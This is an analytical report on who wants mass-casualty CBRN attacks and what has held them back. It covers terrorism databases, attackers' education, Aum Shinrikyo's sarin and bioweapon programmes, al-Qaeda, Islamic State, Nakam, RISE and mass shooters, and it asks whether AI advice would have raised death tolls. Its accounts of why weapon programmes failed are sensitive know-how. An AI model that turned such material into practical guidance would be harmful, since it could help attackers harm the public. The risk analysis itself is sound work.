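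The finding on religion may understate the role of ideology, because alliances may absorb some of ideology's effect, a possibility raised in the 2023 study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 religious groups have many allies, but only 20 of 100 secular groups do. Whatever their beliefs, groups with many allies pursue CBRN weapons 10% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. About eight of the religious groups and three of the secular ones would then pursue the weapons. The difference disappears when we compare only groups with similar numbers of allies. But if the religious groups became allies because they shared a religion, ideology is still part of the explanation, and holding alliances constant has hidden it.

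McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, got a very different result from another dataset. Being an individual rather than a group and having an Islamic ideology were among the strongest predictors of pursuit. The disagreement probably comes partly from the samples, since the 2023 study covers only insurgent organisations. Its entry rule and dates exclude Aum Shinrikyo in its violent years and every lone attacker, who are among those that most worry people who hold the capability view.

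These studies also predict something much broader than a wish for mass death. Asal and colleagues treat a crude poisoning and a serious attempt at a weapon of mass destruction as the same outcome, because genuine attempts are too rare to analyse separately. Even this broader category contains few cases. In the data behind the 2014 study, organisations used or tried to use chemical weapons in only 0.44% of the years observed, and only one organisation used or tried to use a biological weapon. The statistics are therefore a reasonable guide to which insurgents might add a toxic chemical to a bomb, but not to which of them, if any, would start an epidemic.

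START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reports that groups that pursued CBRN weapons tended to be lethal, well connected and based in wealthy countries, but that these factors did not necessarily relate to whether they could acquire a weapon. So the groups most likely to pursue these weapons may not be the most likely to acquire them.

### Attackers' education

Amodei assumes that people with the skill for a catastrophic attack seldom want to carry one out. Studies of terrorists' education give little support to the general version of this claim. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Bergen describes a 2006 study in which he and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists behind five major attacks: the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1998 embassy bombings in Africa, September 11, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings. All the masterminds had university degrees. More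 than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. At least 21 of the 79 therefore had some technical training.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog later examined 335 terrorists, including jihadists and far-right and far-left extremists, for their book *Engineers of Jihad*. According to Bergen, engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university.

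So a technical education doesn't prevent people from becoming terrorists. Amodei replies that those who succeed at difficult attacks will be the capable ones, and this applies to the 79 attackers. But in all five attacks, they put their training into bombs or aircraft, methods that already worked. If educated terrorists were only waiting for enough skill to use unconventional weapons, we might expect more of them to have tried.

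START's database of individuals is a more direct test of the claim, because everyone in it pursued or used a CBRN material. Binder gives the education of 148 of the 541 people. Of these, 105 (71%) had at least some higher education, including 54 who had begun postgraduate study. The most common professional background was medicine, including pharmacology, and degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent. The proportions were similar in the 2014 study, although it had information on only 74 people.

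However, the education of the other 393 people is unknown, and a newspaper is more likely to mention that a suspected poisoner is a pharmacist than that he left school at 16. If none of the 393 had any higher education, the share would fall from 71% to 19%. Binder judges that the people in these records generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. He adds that sophisticated biological work has been extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders who already had legitimate access.

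The deadliest individuals in the database were mostly not experts. Twelve people each carried out plots that killed five or more, and together they killed 203 people. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Killing a dozen or so people with poison evidently takes little training, so these cases provide little evidence about who would attempt an attack that requires a laboratory.

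Even complete records of attackers' education wouldn't show whether trained people are more willing to attack, because skilled people also have more reason to try. Righetti points out that someone with a 20% chance of success after three months' work is more likely to make the effort than someone with a 1% chance after a year. Suppose that a population contains one million trained people and 99 million untrained people, and that 10 of the trained and 90 of the untrained attempt an attack in some period. Each trained person is then about 11 times as likely to attempt one. Suppose also that willing people try only if they think an attack is feasible, and that half of the willing trained people think so but only one in 200 of the willing untrained people do. There must then be 20 willing people among the trained and 18,000 among the untrained, so a trained person would be only about a ninth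 as likely to be willing as an untrained person.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Amodei could be right about willingness even if trained people were heavily over-represented among attackers. This would not be reassuring, because the 18,000 willing but untrained people would hardly appear in the records until something convinced them that an attack was feasible.

### From attempts to intent

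The records probably understate how many people have tried. START uses only public sources, and governments don't publish every plot they stop. In the United States, state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent. Righetti found only about eight publicly reported incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a toxin from castor beans, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than 10 people a year intended to use it.

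Those guesses may be too high, but the figure of eight, which comes from a Wikipedia list, is almost certainly too low. START's experimental database of purely criminal events, which mostly covers 2014 to 2023, contains about 20 involving ricin, judging from the percentages Binder gives. About a dozen of these were in the United States, if the American share is the same as for criminal events in general (62%). Counts of terrorism leave out most such cases because the offender had no ideology. For that reason, START's main database omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the American president since 2012.

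Governments can also distort the data by choosing what to publish. Americans make up 35% of the individuals whose location is known, which Binder thinks mostly reflects how open American courts are. Of the 24 events recorded in China over 35 years, 22 come from 1998, when the authorities reported a series of incidents by a single group. The number of recorded plots also varies with police effort, so a year with many foiled plots may reflect more plotters or more intensive investigation.

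Failures are especially likely to go unrecorded. In the 2014 study, the most common outcome was that the perpetrator succeeded in using the weapon, which seems implausible for something so difficult. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias is no doubt part of the reason, since abandoned experiments don't make the news as attacks do. In one extreme case, all 22 events in the database with an anti-abortion motive were attacks, and it is hard to believe that nobody in that movement ever planned one and gave up.

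Counts of attempts leave out people who never tried because they thought it impossible. Better reporting wouldn't help, because these people did nothing to report. If there are 10 attempts in a decade, they could come from 10 willing people who all believed they could succeed, or from 10,000 willing people of whom one in a thousand believed it. The motive view depends on something like the first explanation and the capability view on something like the second, so the number of attempts alone can't show which view is right.

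However, the same records probably greatly overcount the people who want mass death. In the 2014 study, the most common way of delivering a chemical was to tamper with food, drink or consumer products. More than 90% of the perpetrators caused fewer than five deaths. Cults carried out the two deadliest cases, and a large proportion of the dead were their own members.

Some of the recorded events may not have happened. The 2014 study began with 215 identified perpetrators and set aside 52 of them, nearly a quarter, as too uncertain. In 33 cases there was only an accusation or suspicion, such as a government blaming a poisoning on the rebels it was fighting. Another 13 perpetrators may have been smugglers who never planned to use the material themselves.

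A large death toll doesn't prove intent either. Binder's criminal database contains 71 events, which together caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, and he notes that high casualties sometimes resulted from ignorance or indifference. Several offenders released a chemical among the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. Such offenders are dangerous and may not care who dies, but they are not trying to kill as many people as possible.

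Researchers disagree about how many events remain once these are set aside. Ackerman and Jacome write that many of the 517 cases known by 2016 are believed to have been attempts at attacks on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, but they don't give a number. For biological weapons, Righetti relies partly on a list by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found about two people with science degrees who might have turned to an agent capable of causing an epidemic. These claims are compatible, since an attacker can try to kill hundreds with a chemical without trying to start an epidemic, but they show that the count depends heavily on the kind of attack included. Asal and colleagues say that intended casualties would be a better measure than actual casualties, if anyone could collect the data.

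Abandoned plots may be the best substitute available. START knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple switched from ricin to a bomb in 2016. A cell in Sydney directed by the Islamic State switched from a chemical plan to a bomb on an aircraft in 2017, then returned to a chemical plan when the bomb failed. Binder thinks many people who carried out successful conventional attacks may also have considered a CBRN weapon first, without anyone finding out.

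In these cases the plotters changed weapons but still wanted to attack. That fits the matching view best, since they seem to have wanted whatever would work. So a tool that made the unconventional option easier might have kept some of them from switching. It is much less clear whether more people would have died, because the weapons they gave up were mostly crude, and a bomb in a crowded place or on an aircraft could easily have killed more.

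## Groups that did want mass death, and what limited them

For a handful of groups, researchers can learn from confessions, interviews and trial records what the members wanted and why they fell short. Database entries rarely include this information. The record is fullest for Aum Shinrikyo. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed senior members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Their account of the cult's biological programme is less reliable than the rest because Seiichi Endo, who ran it, did not talk to them.

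### How Aum came to want mass killing

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984, and his early sermons forbade killing. He soon began to predict a worldwide catastrophe, which he said he could prevent if 30,000 people became monks and nuns under him. By the end of 1989, 390 had done so, and he was promising to save only his followers rather than the whole world.

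Aum's first murder grew out of the cover-up of an accidental death. In September 1988 a follower drowned during training, and Asahara's circle secretly burned the body because a scandal would have hurt Aum's bid for legal status as a religion. The following February they strangled the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave the group and might have gone to the police. In April Asahara preached the doctrine of *poa*, under which an enlightened person may kill someone with bad karma to save him from hell. In November his men murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

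Aum's leaders therefore committed their first murder before Asahara offered them a doctrine to justify it. Someone screening Japanese sects for murderous beliefs in January 1989 would probably have missed Aum.

During 1989 Asahara also decided to hasten Armageddon instead of waiting for it. He tried politics first, reasoning that defeat would be a sign from God to proceed with the destruction. Aum put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990, spent about $7 million and won no seats. Asahara got 1,783 votes out of roughly 500,000. Danzig and colleagues think this rejection hardened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving. He then ordered Endo and others to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, one of the most powerful poisons known.

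Aum fitted out three trucks to spray the product around two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. At about the same time, Asahara summoned his followers to a seminar on the remote island of Ishigaki to escape a coming disaster, and about 1,000 went. This is good evidence that he expected the spraying to kill a great many people, although the seminar also gained him many new monks and nuns.

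Asahara did not want everybody dead. He expected to emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ with his followers around him. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Aum hoped to set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Aum's money, scientists and secrecy

Few terrorist groups have had Aum's resources. An article in CTC Sentinel estimates that it received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* estimates its assets at more than $1 billion. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that the usual estimate of its membership was 10,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Russia, with fewer than 3,000 of the Japanese members living as full-time devotees. The six leaders most involved in the weapons programmes had studied physics, telecommunications,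 agricultural engineering, virology, medicine and chemistry.

Very few members of Aum Shinrikyo knew what its weapons programmes were for. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts roughly a dozen members of the inner circle who personally carried out the crimes. About 100 members helped build and run the sarin plant, but most ordinary members either knew little or believed that Aum was preparing to defend itself against attack. A group can therefore pursue mass death without all its members sharing that aim. In Aum, a dozen people wanted mass death or at least went along with it, while thousands of others unknowingly supplied the money and labour.

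The violence did not split Aum's leadership either, though Jenkins's reasoning suggests it would have. Danzig and colleagues found that shared guilt bound the leaders together, and saw no sign that any of them objected when the group moved from strangling critics to poisoning strangers. Asahara dealt quickly with doubts. When his doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, became depressed after helping to kill the Sakamoto family, Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. When the interviewers asked Nakagawa years later whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that, unfortunately, it had not.

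### Why Aum's biological weapons failed

Aum members recalled producing about 450 tonnes of liquid in their attempts to make botulinum toxin, and it apparently harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. In 1993 the cult sprayed 10 to 20 tonnes of an anthrax preparation from a roof and a truck in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell and some birds and pets may have died, but no person is known to have fallen ill.

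Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its anthrax was a type used in vaccines. But he also thinks any of several other problems would probably have been enough to cause the failure. The sprayers worked very badly, and a member recalled that one "spouted like a whale". Other microbes also contaminated the tanks, and members had no reliable way to tell whether the product was potent.

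Aum's most important shortage was practical skill. Endo had trained on viruses but was trying to grow bacteria, which takes hands-on experience. Danzig told reporters at the study's launch that a trained chemist, by contrast, can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum had the money to hire a first-rate bacteriologist but couldn't recruit one openly. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma, because limiting who knows the secret also limits the skills they can draw on.

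The way Aum was organised made this worse. Endo owed his position to his religious standing and his success at raising money, so he kept it when his work failed. He blamed the sprayers, others blamed the bacteria, and secrecy prevented anyone from getting an independent opinion. According to Bleek, Asahara explained the failures by concluding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

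### Aum's sarin

Aum came much closer to mass killing with chemicals. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, learned to make sarin in a laboratory, largely from published work. Asahara then demanded a plant that could make two tonnes a day. The builders rushed the job, and pipes leaked. After a serious accident in July 1994 and further trouble, the plant closed in December without producing sarin on an industrial scale. Tsuchiya said that superiors who knew less chemistry than he did had overruled him on how to make it.

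The laboratory still made enough sarin to kill people. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges Aum considered hostile. The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks together killed 20 people.

The toll in Tokyo depended heavily on luck. Aum's leaders had destroyed their purest sarin some months before the attack because they feared discovery. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and released it crudely. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack would have been deadlier if the cult had kept the pure sarin or dispersed the impure batch better. They add that many people underrate Aum's chemical programme by judging it on that one attack. Nakagawa thought the cult would have managed mass production within a few years.

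The choice of target also suggests that Aum's deadliest attack was not an attempt to bring about Armageddon. The trains ran to Kasumigaseki, the Tokyo district that houses government ministries and the National Police Agency, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Police raided Aum's buildings two days later. The leaders probably wanted to throw the police into confusion.

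The Japanese police were very slow to act against Aum, and did little even after relatives found one of its badges in the Sakamotos' home. But in autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, convinced that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. Aum lost time, equipment and its best sarin because of police action or the fear of it, though that fear never changed what its leaders wanted.

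### Al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden wanted to drive the United States out of Muslim countries, and he presented the killing of Americans as retaliation. Asked in 1998 about chemical and nuclear arms, he said that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. Al-Qaeda's biological work began around the time in 1999 when his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote a memo explaining his own interest in such weapons. Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who apparently failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. The official US inquiry into the September 11 attacks found that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a California university, then spent several months trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar.

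The American invasion of Afghanistan ended that work in late 2001, and Malaysia arrested Sufaat when he came home. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues suggest that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. By that measure, Sufaat would have had barely enough time even if everything had gone well.

Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort was mostly talk. Bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist Pakistan had dismissed from its nuclear programme for his militant views, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden told him that al-Qaeda had material for one, which was almost certainly untrue. In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". This looks like the kind of nuclear bluff Jenkins described in 1977.

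In May 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a militant Saudi cleric, issued a ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against Americans. He argued that the United States had, by his count, killed nearly ten million Muslims, so a weapon that killed ten million Americans would be lawful retaliation. He added that military necessity alone could justify such weapons. He recanted on Saudi television later that year, but he was in custody, so the recantation may mean little. Al-Qaeda's programme was already four years old when al-Fahd wrote the ruling, so the ruling cannot have started it. As in Aum, a formal religious justification came after leaders had made their choice. But the ruling's existence suggests that some potential supporters needed persuading.

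The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that al-Qaeda operatives had planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway in 2003, and that Zawahiri called off the attack about 45 days beforehand. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later wrote that Zawahiri had wanted "something better". If so, the cancellation would not be a sign of restraint, because al-Qaeda would have rejected the plan as too small to follow September 11. Zawahiri may equally have doubted that the device would work. Some American officials questioned whether the plot was ever serious, and no published evidence settles the matter.

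Al-Qaeda's leaders were willing to kill on a huge scale, but they were much less attached to unconventional weapons than Asahara was. They treated such weapons as one option among several, and while Sufaat was still setting up his laboratory, other members were preparing to hijack aircraft. Lack of skill and the loss of Afghanistan limited the programme, and having an effective alternative probably did too.

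### Islamic State

Islamic State combined prophecies about the end of the world with a practical wish to govern. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times against Iraqi troops and Syrian Kurdish forces, and from 2015 to 2017 it put mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, into bombs and rockets. Its mustard was much less concentrated than the mustard armies used in the First World War. American forces captured one of the programme's leaders in 2016, and in 2017 the group lost Mosul, where it had used university laboratories.

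Islamic State had the best chance any terrorist group has had to build mass-casualty weapons in the open. It drew some 40,000 recruits from abroad, but it had to work under constant air attack.

Islamic State's poor results with chemicals are weak evidence of how many people it wanted to kill. In June 2014 its gunmen shot more than 1,500 unarmed military cadets near Tikrit, more people than terrorists killed with CBRN materials in all the incidents Binder recorded from 1990 to 2024. The group could kill thousands of prisoners with rifles, so it needed chemicals mainly to frighten soldiers and drive them from their positions.

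### Why neither group chose a contagious disease

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had two good reasons to prefer weapons that do not spread from one person to another, such as chlorine, mustard agent, cyanide and anthrax.

One was convenience, since chlorine is common across the Middle East, where waterworks use it, and Danzig and colleagues judge chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones. The other was control. An epidemic begun in New York could reach Cairo or Karachi, and al-Fahd's argument from retaliation does not justify killing Muslims there. Islamic State would have had even more to lose, because it ruled millions of people close to its enemies.

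Aum helps to separate these explanations, because it had no wider public to protect and taught that outsiders were beyond saving. Yet the agents it worked on seriously, botulinum toxin and anthrax, don't spread between people either. (Writers often say that Asahara went to Zaire in 1992 to look for the Ebola virus, but no evidence has emerged that the cult obtained any.) Danzig and colleagues think Aum chose bacteria partly because most people at the time understood biological weapons to be bacteria. Habit and difficulty may therefore be enough to explain why groups have avoided contagious agents, even without any reluctance to start an epidemic.

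At least one member of Islamic State was curious about such agents. In 2014 reporters in Syria examined a laptop that had belonged to a Tunisian recruit with a scientific education. It contained a document on using plague as a weapon, along with al-Fahd's ruling. The document doesn't show that a weapons programme existed, but it weakens the claim that jihadists rule out contagion on principle. Leaders with territory or supporters to lose are probably reluctant to use it, though the record doesn't show how firm that reluctance is.

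### Nakam and RISE

No small group is known to have planned in detail to kill more people than Nakam did, though it had no wish to end the world. Nakam, Hebrew for "revenge", was a group of about 50 Holocaust survivors led by the poet and former partisan Abba Kovner. They planned to kill six million Germans, one for each murdered Jew, by poisoning the water supplies of several cities. Some of them found work inside a waterworks.

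Kovner obtained poison in Palestine, but British police arrested him in December 1945 on his way back to Europe, and a companion threw most of the poison into the sea. Zionist leaders had opposed the plan, and some of the group's members suspected them of informing the British. In April 1946 the group turned to a smaller target and spread arsenic on about 3,000 loaves meant for a camp near Nuremberg that held captured SS men. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but no death has been confirmed.

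Policing stopped the larger plan, possibly with help from the group's own constituency, and lack of skill may have limited the smaller one. Nakam also shows that people can plan the death of millions without holding strange beliefs. Its members had suffered an enormous crime and wanted retribution in kind.

RISE was much less formidable. Two college students in Chicago, aged 18 and 19, founded it in 1971 because they thought humanity was destroying nature. One of them had access to a hospital laboratory and grew several kinds of bacteria, including the one that causes typhoid. They first hoped to kill nearly everyone on Earth, and later reduced the plan to poisoning water in and around Chicago. Ordinary water treatment would probably have stopped the attack, but they never attempted it because two recruits went to the authorities in January 1972.

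RISE's founders had to approach other people, and some of those people were horrified, which is how Kallenborn and Ackerman would expect a large aim to fail. A better tool might not have removed this problem, because the founders needed recruits to repopulate the planet as well as to carry out the attack. Someone who only wanted everyone dead would not have needed recruits for repopulation.

### The Rajneeshees

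The terrorists who made the most people ill with a pathogen were not trying to kill anyone. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a commune in rural Oregon and wanted to win control of the county government. They contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella to test a plan for keeping voters at home on election day. The attack made 751 people ill, and nobody died.

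Their success with salmonella weakens any claim that groups of that era were incapable of using biological weapons. The commune had a licensed medical laboratory, bought its bacteria from a commercial supplier and had a nurse in charge of the work. Its task was also far easier than Aum's, because it used a common germ and did not need to spread it through the air. Members reportedly considered more dangerous germs and decided against them. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and investigators learned of the attack only a year later, after the group's leaders fell out.

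The conspirators' limited motive kept the death toll at zero. They were skilled enough to make hundreds of people ill and kept the plot secret for a year, which is more than Aum's biologists achieved.

### Three kinds of world-ending ideology

Kallenborn and Ackerman sort the beliefs that could lead a group to destroy humanity or civilisation into three categories. The evidence that anyone has acted on these beliefs is very uneven.

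**Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Only followers who try to bring about the destruction themselves are dangerous, since the others wait for God or extraterrestrials to do it. Aum is the clearest case of a group that acted. The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, a far-right Christian group in Arkansas, stored cyanide in the 1980s to poison city water supplies and hasten the Second Coming, but federal agents besieged its compound in 1985 and found the cyanide. Kallenborn and Ackerman also list Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in California in 1997 without harming anyone else.

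**Extreme environmentalism** holds that humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. It has produced more writing than violence. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research into a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish thinker Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. A manifesto by the Gaia Liberation Front described humanity as a cancer. RISE is the only group known to have taken steps towards killing on this scale, while Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down industrial society, posted bombs to individuals. Danzig and colleagues would worry about an environmental group because it might attract many members with training in biology.

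**Strong negative utilitarianism** is the view that only the reduction of suffering matters. Taken literally, it seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead can't suffer. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected to the theory by describing a "benevolent world-exploder" who would do this. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had adopted it as a platform. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 held related views, but he attacked only one building.

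The classification is useful for deciding which groups the police should watch, but it would have missed Nakam, whose members did not want to end the world, and Aum before 1985, when Asahara's pupils came to learn yoga.

### Which groups would better help have made deadlier?

A tool that gives technical advice can remove only technical obstacles. The judgements below assume that each group kept the same aims and faced the same opposition, but could consult a patient expert on chemistry or biology.

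| Group | What mainly limited it | Would expert advice have led to far more deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Aum, chemical weapons | Poor management, haste and fear of the police | Very likely |
| Aum, biological weapons | Lack of skill and a harmless strain | Possibly |
| Al-Qaeda | No dangerous strain, too little time and a good alternative | Possibly, with another year or two |
| Islamic State | Weak chemistry and military pressure | Some more on the battlefield |
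| Nakam | Arrest | Probably not in the main plan; perhaps in the bread plot |
| RISE | Informers and lack of skill | Only if the recruits had kept quiet |
| Rajneeshees | No wish to kill | No |

Aum's chemical programme is the only case where we can say with confidence that greater capability would have led to more deaths. This offers limited reassurance, because one success by a group like Aum might have killed more people than all the other groups combined. The sample is also very small.

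The effect of advice on Aum's biologists would have depended on their strain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a group has a one-in-five chance of success at each of four stages: getting a dangerous strain, growing it, keeping it potent and spreading it. Its chance of completing all four is 0.16%. If advice raised the last three chances to three in five but didn't help the group get the strain, the overall chance would be about 4.3%, or 27 times as high, and more than 95% of attempts would still fail. The example supports Karnofsky's case for controls on materials.

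The strongest reason to think AI would have helped Aum is that the group's need for secrecy limited its access to expertise. Its leaders could not bring in a bacteriologist or ask a stranger to check their work without risking exposure. A model running on their own computers would have let them get expert advice and check their work without telling anyone else. A model run by a company would have been riskier, since the company might have noticed what they were asking.

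Even so, advice helps only if the people in charge follow it. Tsuchiya was the best chemist in the cult, and by his account his superiors ignored him. They might have listened to a machine that Asahara trusted, or they might have ignored it too and kept demanding two tonnes a day.

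## What mass shooters and other lone attackers want

Informers, uneasy supporters and leaders who overruled their own chemist did much to stop Aum, RISE and Nakam. A lone attacker has no such people to get in the way, but also nobody to supply a missing skill, which is why people expect AI to help them most. How much that help matters depends on what lone attackers want, and especially on how many would want a weapon that works slowly, out of sight and on whoever happens to be nearby.

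### The main studies

The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley built The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database*, which covers American shootings since 1966 that killed at least four people, mainly in public places. It leaves out robberies and domestic disputes. The research organisation CNA (2026) counts 198 shootings by 202 people in the latest version, with 1,410 deaths, or about seven per attack. (The project's website gives 202 shootings and 1,446 deaths, probably because it counts attacks by two gunmen twice.)

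The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) uses a lower threshold and counts attacks with any weapon. It covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each killed or injured at least three people. In total, these attacks killed 513 people. Lone attackers carried out all but five of the attacks. Attackers used guns in 126 cases, blades in 28, vehicles in 18, and explosives and arson in three each. The report lists no attacks with poison or disease.

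*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), a standard study of lone-actor terrorists, examined 119 of them. They fitted no single profile and rarely acted on impulse. Most had let someone know about their grievance, beliefs or plans, and they regularly dealt with a wider movement. In *Lone-actor terrorism*, a later review of the research, Gill concluded that lone-actor terrorists look and behave much like mass murderers and that ideology is seldom their whole motive. It therefore makes sense to consider the two groups together.

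All these studies cover only people who acted with the weapons they could get, so they leave out anyone who would attack only with something far deadlier than a rifle.

Secret Service analysts recorded three or more motives for some attacks and could find none for 18% of all attacks. The last three columns below are judgements rather than findings.

| Motive | Attacks | Highest possible death toll? | Chosen target? | Being seen to kill? |
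|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grievance | 88 (51%) | Seldom | Usually | Sometimes |
| Ideology or hatred of a group | 32 (18%) | Often, within the hated group | Yes, by type of person | Often |
| Psychotic symptoms | 25 (14%) | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Desire to kill | 12 (7%) | Sometimes | Seldom | Probably |
| Fame | 10 (6%) | Often | Only if it draws attention | Usually |
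| Wish to die | 33 (19%), on a separate measure | Not in itself | No | No |

### Personal grievance

In 55 of the 173 attacks, the attacker targeted particular people, mostly wives and girlfriends, colleagues, relatives and neighbours. A grievance was at least part of the motive in 54 of those 55. These attackers stopped voluntarily 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the rest. Stopping when they could have continued is good evidence that most of them did not want to kill as many people as possible.

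But attackers can also harm people who had no part in their grievance. In 45 of the 55 attacks, the attacker also harmed at least one person at random. Since 88 attacks involved a grievance, at least 34 of the aggrieved attackers had no particular person in mind. A man who hates his manager may shoot at everyone in the building, and a man who can't find a girlfriend may shoot at couples in a shopping centre.

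The gunman who attacked a newspaper office in Annapolis in 2018 combined a grievance with patience and a wish to kill many people. He had fought the paper in court for years. He filmed the exits a year beforehand, picked a day when a board meeting would fill the office, blocked the doors from outside and killed five employees. He had bought a lifetime chess membership to prepare for prison. He had the persistence for a long technical project, but an epidemic would have been useless to him because he wanted to kill the people at the newspaper, not the general public.

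### Fame

Fame is a rarer motive but a more worrying one, because a killer who wants attention has a reason to kill more people. Lankford (2016), in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, searched suicide notes, manifestos, videos and earlier research for gunmen who had explicitly revealed a desire for fame. He found 24, of whom 18 attacked in the United States. Those 18 killed an average of 7.2 people, compared with 3.0 for 201 other American gunmen. They were also much younger, with an average age of 20 compared with 35. One of them, who attacked an Oregon college in 2015, had written that "the more people you kill, the more you're in the limelight".

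The difference in deaths comes from very few attacks. An average of 7.2 deaths for each of the 18 fame-seekers makes about 130. The two Columbine gunmen (each credited with all 13 deaths there) and the gunmen at Virginia Tech and Sandy Hook Elementary School account for 84 of them. The other 14 killed about 3.3 people each, hardly more than the comparison group. Lankford also had more material to search after notorious attacks, which probably put some of the deadliest gunmen into the fame-seeking group. Still, the few deadliest attackers matter more here than the average, because if the wish for fame makes no difference to most attackers but leads a few to kill dozens, those few are the people who might want a deadlier weapon.

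Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, examined the 34 American public mass shootings between 1966 and August 2019 that killed eight or more people. They found explicit evidence that the attacker wanted fame or attention in 25% of the attacks before 2010 and 56% of those after. The share in which the attacker had worked out a strategy for killing more people rose from 31% to 61%, or about 16 of the 34 attacks across both periods. The median public mass shooting killed five people in both periods, so the rise in deaths per attack was confined to the deadliest ones.

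Some of the increase in attackers who say they want fame may just reflect how easy it has become to publish one's reasons. Lankford and Silver reply that investigators were just as thorough in earlier decades and that attackers could always leave a letter. This is fair, but a man who would have kept a private diary in 1985 might well post his thoughts today.

These gunmen often wanted to kill far more people than they did. A teenager who attacked a school in Townville, South Carolina, in 2016 wrote that he would probably kill 50 or 60 people, or perhaps 150 if he was lucky. He shot his father at home, then killed one child at the school. The Columbine gunmen hoped to kill 250. For people like this, lack of capability clearly limited the number of deaths, as the capability view holds.

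Attackers who want attention have good reason to choose guns. Lankford and Silver point out that between September 11 and 2019, 23 shootings in the United States killed eight or more people, while no bombing or hijacking did, despite dozens of attempts. The same reasoning would favour another weapon, such as a disease, if it became as dependable. A deliberate epidemic would also be very surprising, and that novelty might add to its appeal. Eurasia Review reports a study in which fame-seekers' attacks were about three times as surprising as other attacks, measured against what earlier gunmen had done, and surprise brought the attackers fame whatever the death toll.

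A gunman becomes famous within hours, but someone who released a pathogen might wait weeks for anyone to notice, and would then have to convince the world that the outbreak was deliberate and his own work. Being watched in the act may matter less than people assume, since only 10% of the gunmen in The Violence Project's data filmed or staged their attacks. About a quarter left a manifesto, a video or something similar, and someone who released a pathogen could do the same. A biological weapon could therefore appeal to attackers who want fame, but probably only to the minority who can tolerate a long wait and uncertain recognition.

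### Wanting to die

The wish to die is much more common than the wish for fame. According to the National Institute of Justice, 30% of the mass shooters in Peterson and Densley's data were suicidal before the shooting and another 39% became suicidal during it. In the Secret Service's broader sample, attackers killed themselves in 42 of 173 cases.

Suicidal people have fewer reasons for restraint because they don't fear prison or retaliation, and they may not fear infection. But a wish to die doesn't require any victims, and those who do want to take others with them can do so with a rifle in a few minutes. A laboratory project would require someone in despair to stay alive and organised for months. The wish to die therefore doesn't give someone a reason to kill on a large scale, though it makes an attacker who already has one more dangerous.

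Psychotic symptoms are harder to generalise about. Of the 25 attackers whose symptoms contributed to the motive, at least 12 heard or saw things that weren't there, and one believed that voices were telling him to kill his victims. A delusion could make any weapon seem necessary, including a disease. Delusions would usually also make a long series of exact steps harder to carry out, although an AI tutor might reduce that difficulty somewhat.

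### Ideology and hatred of a group

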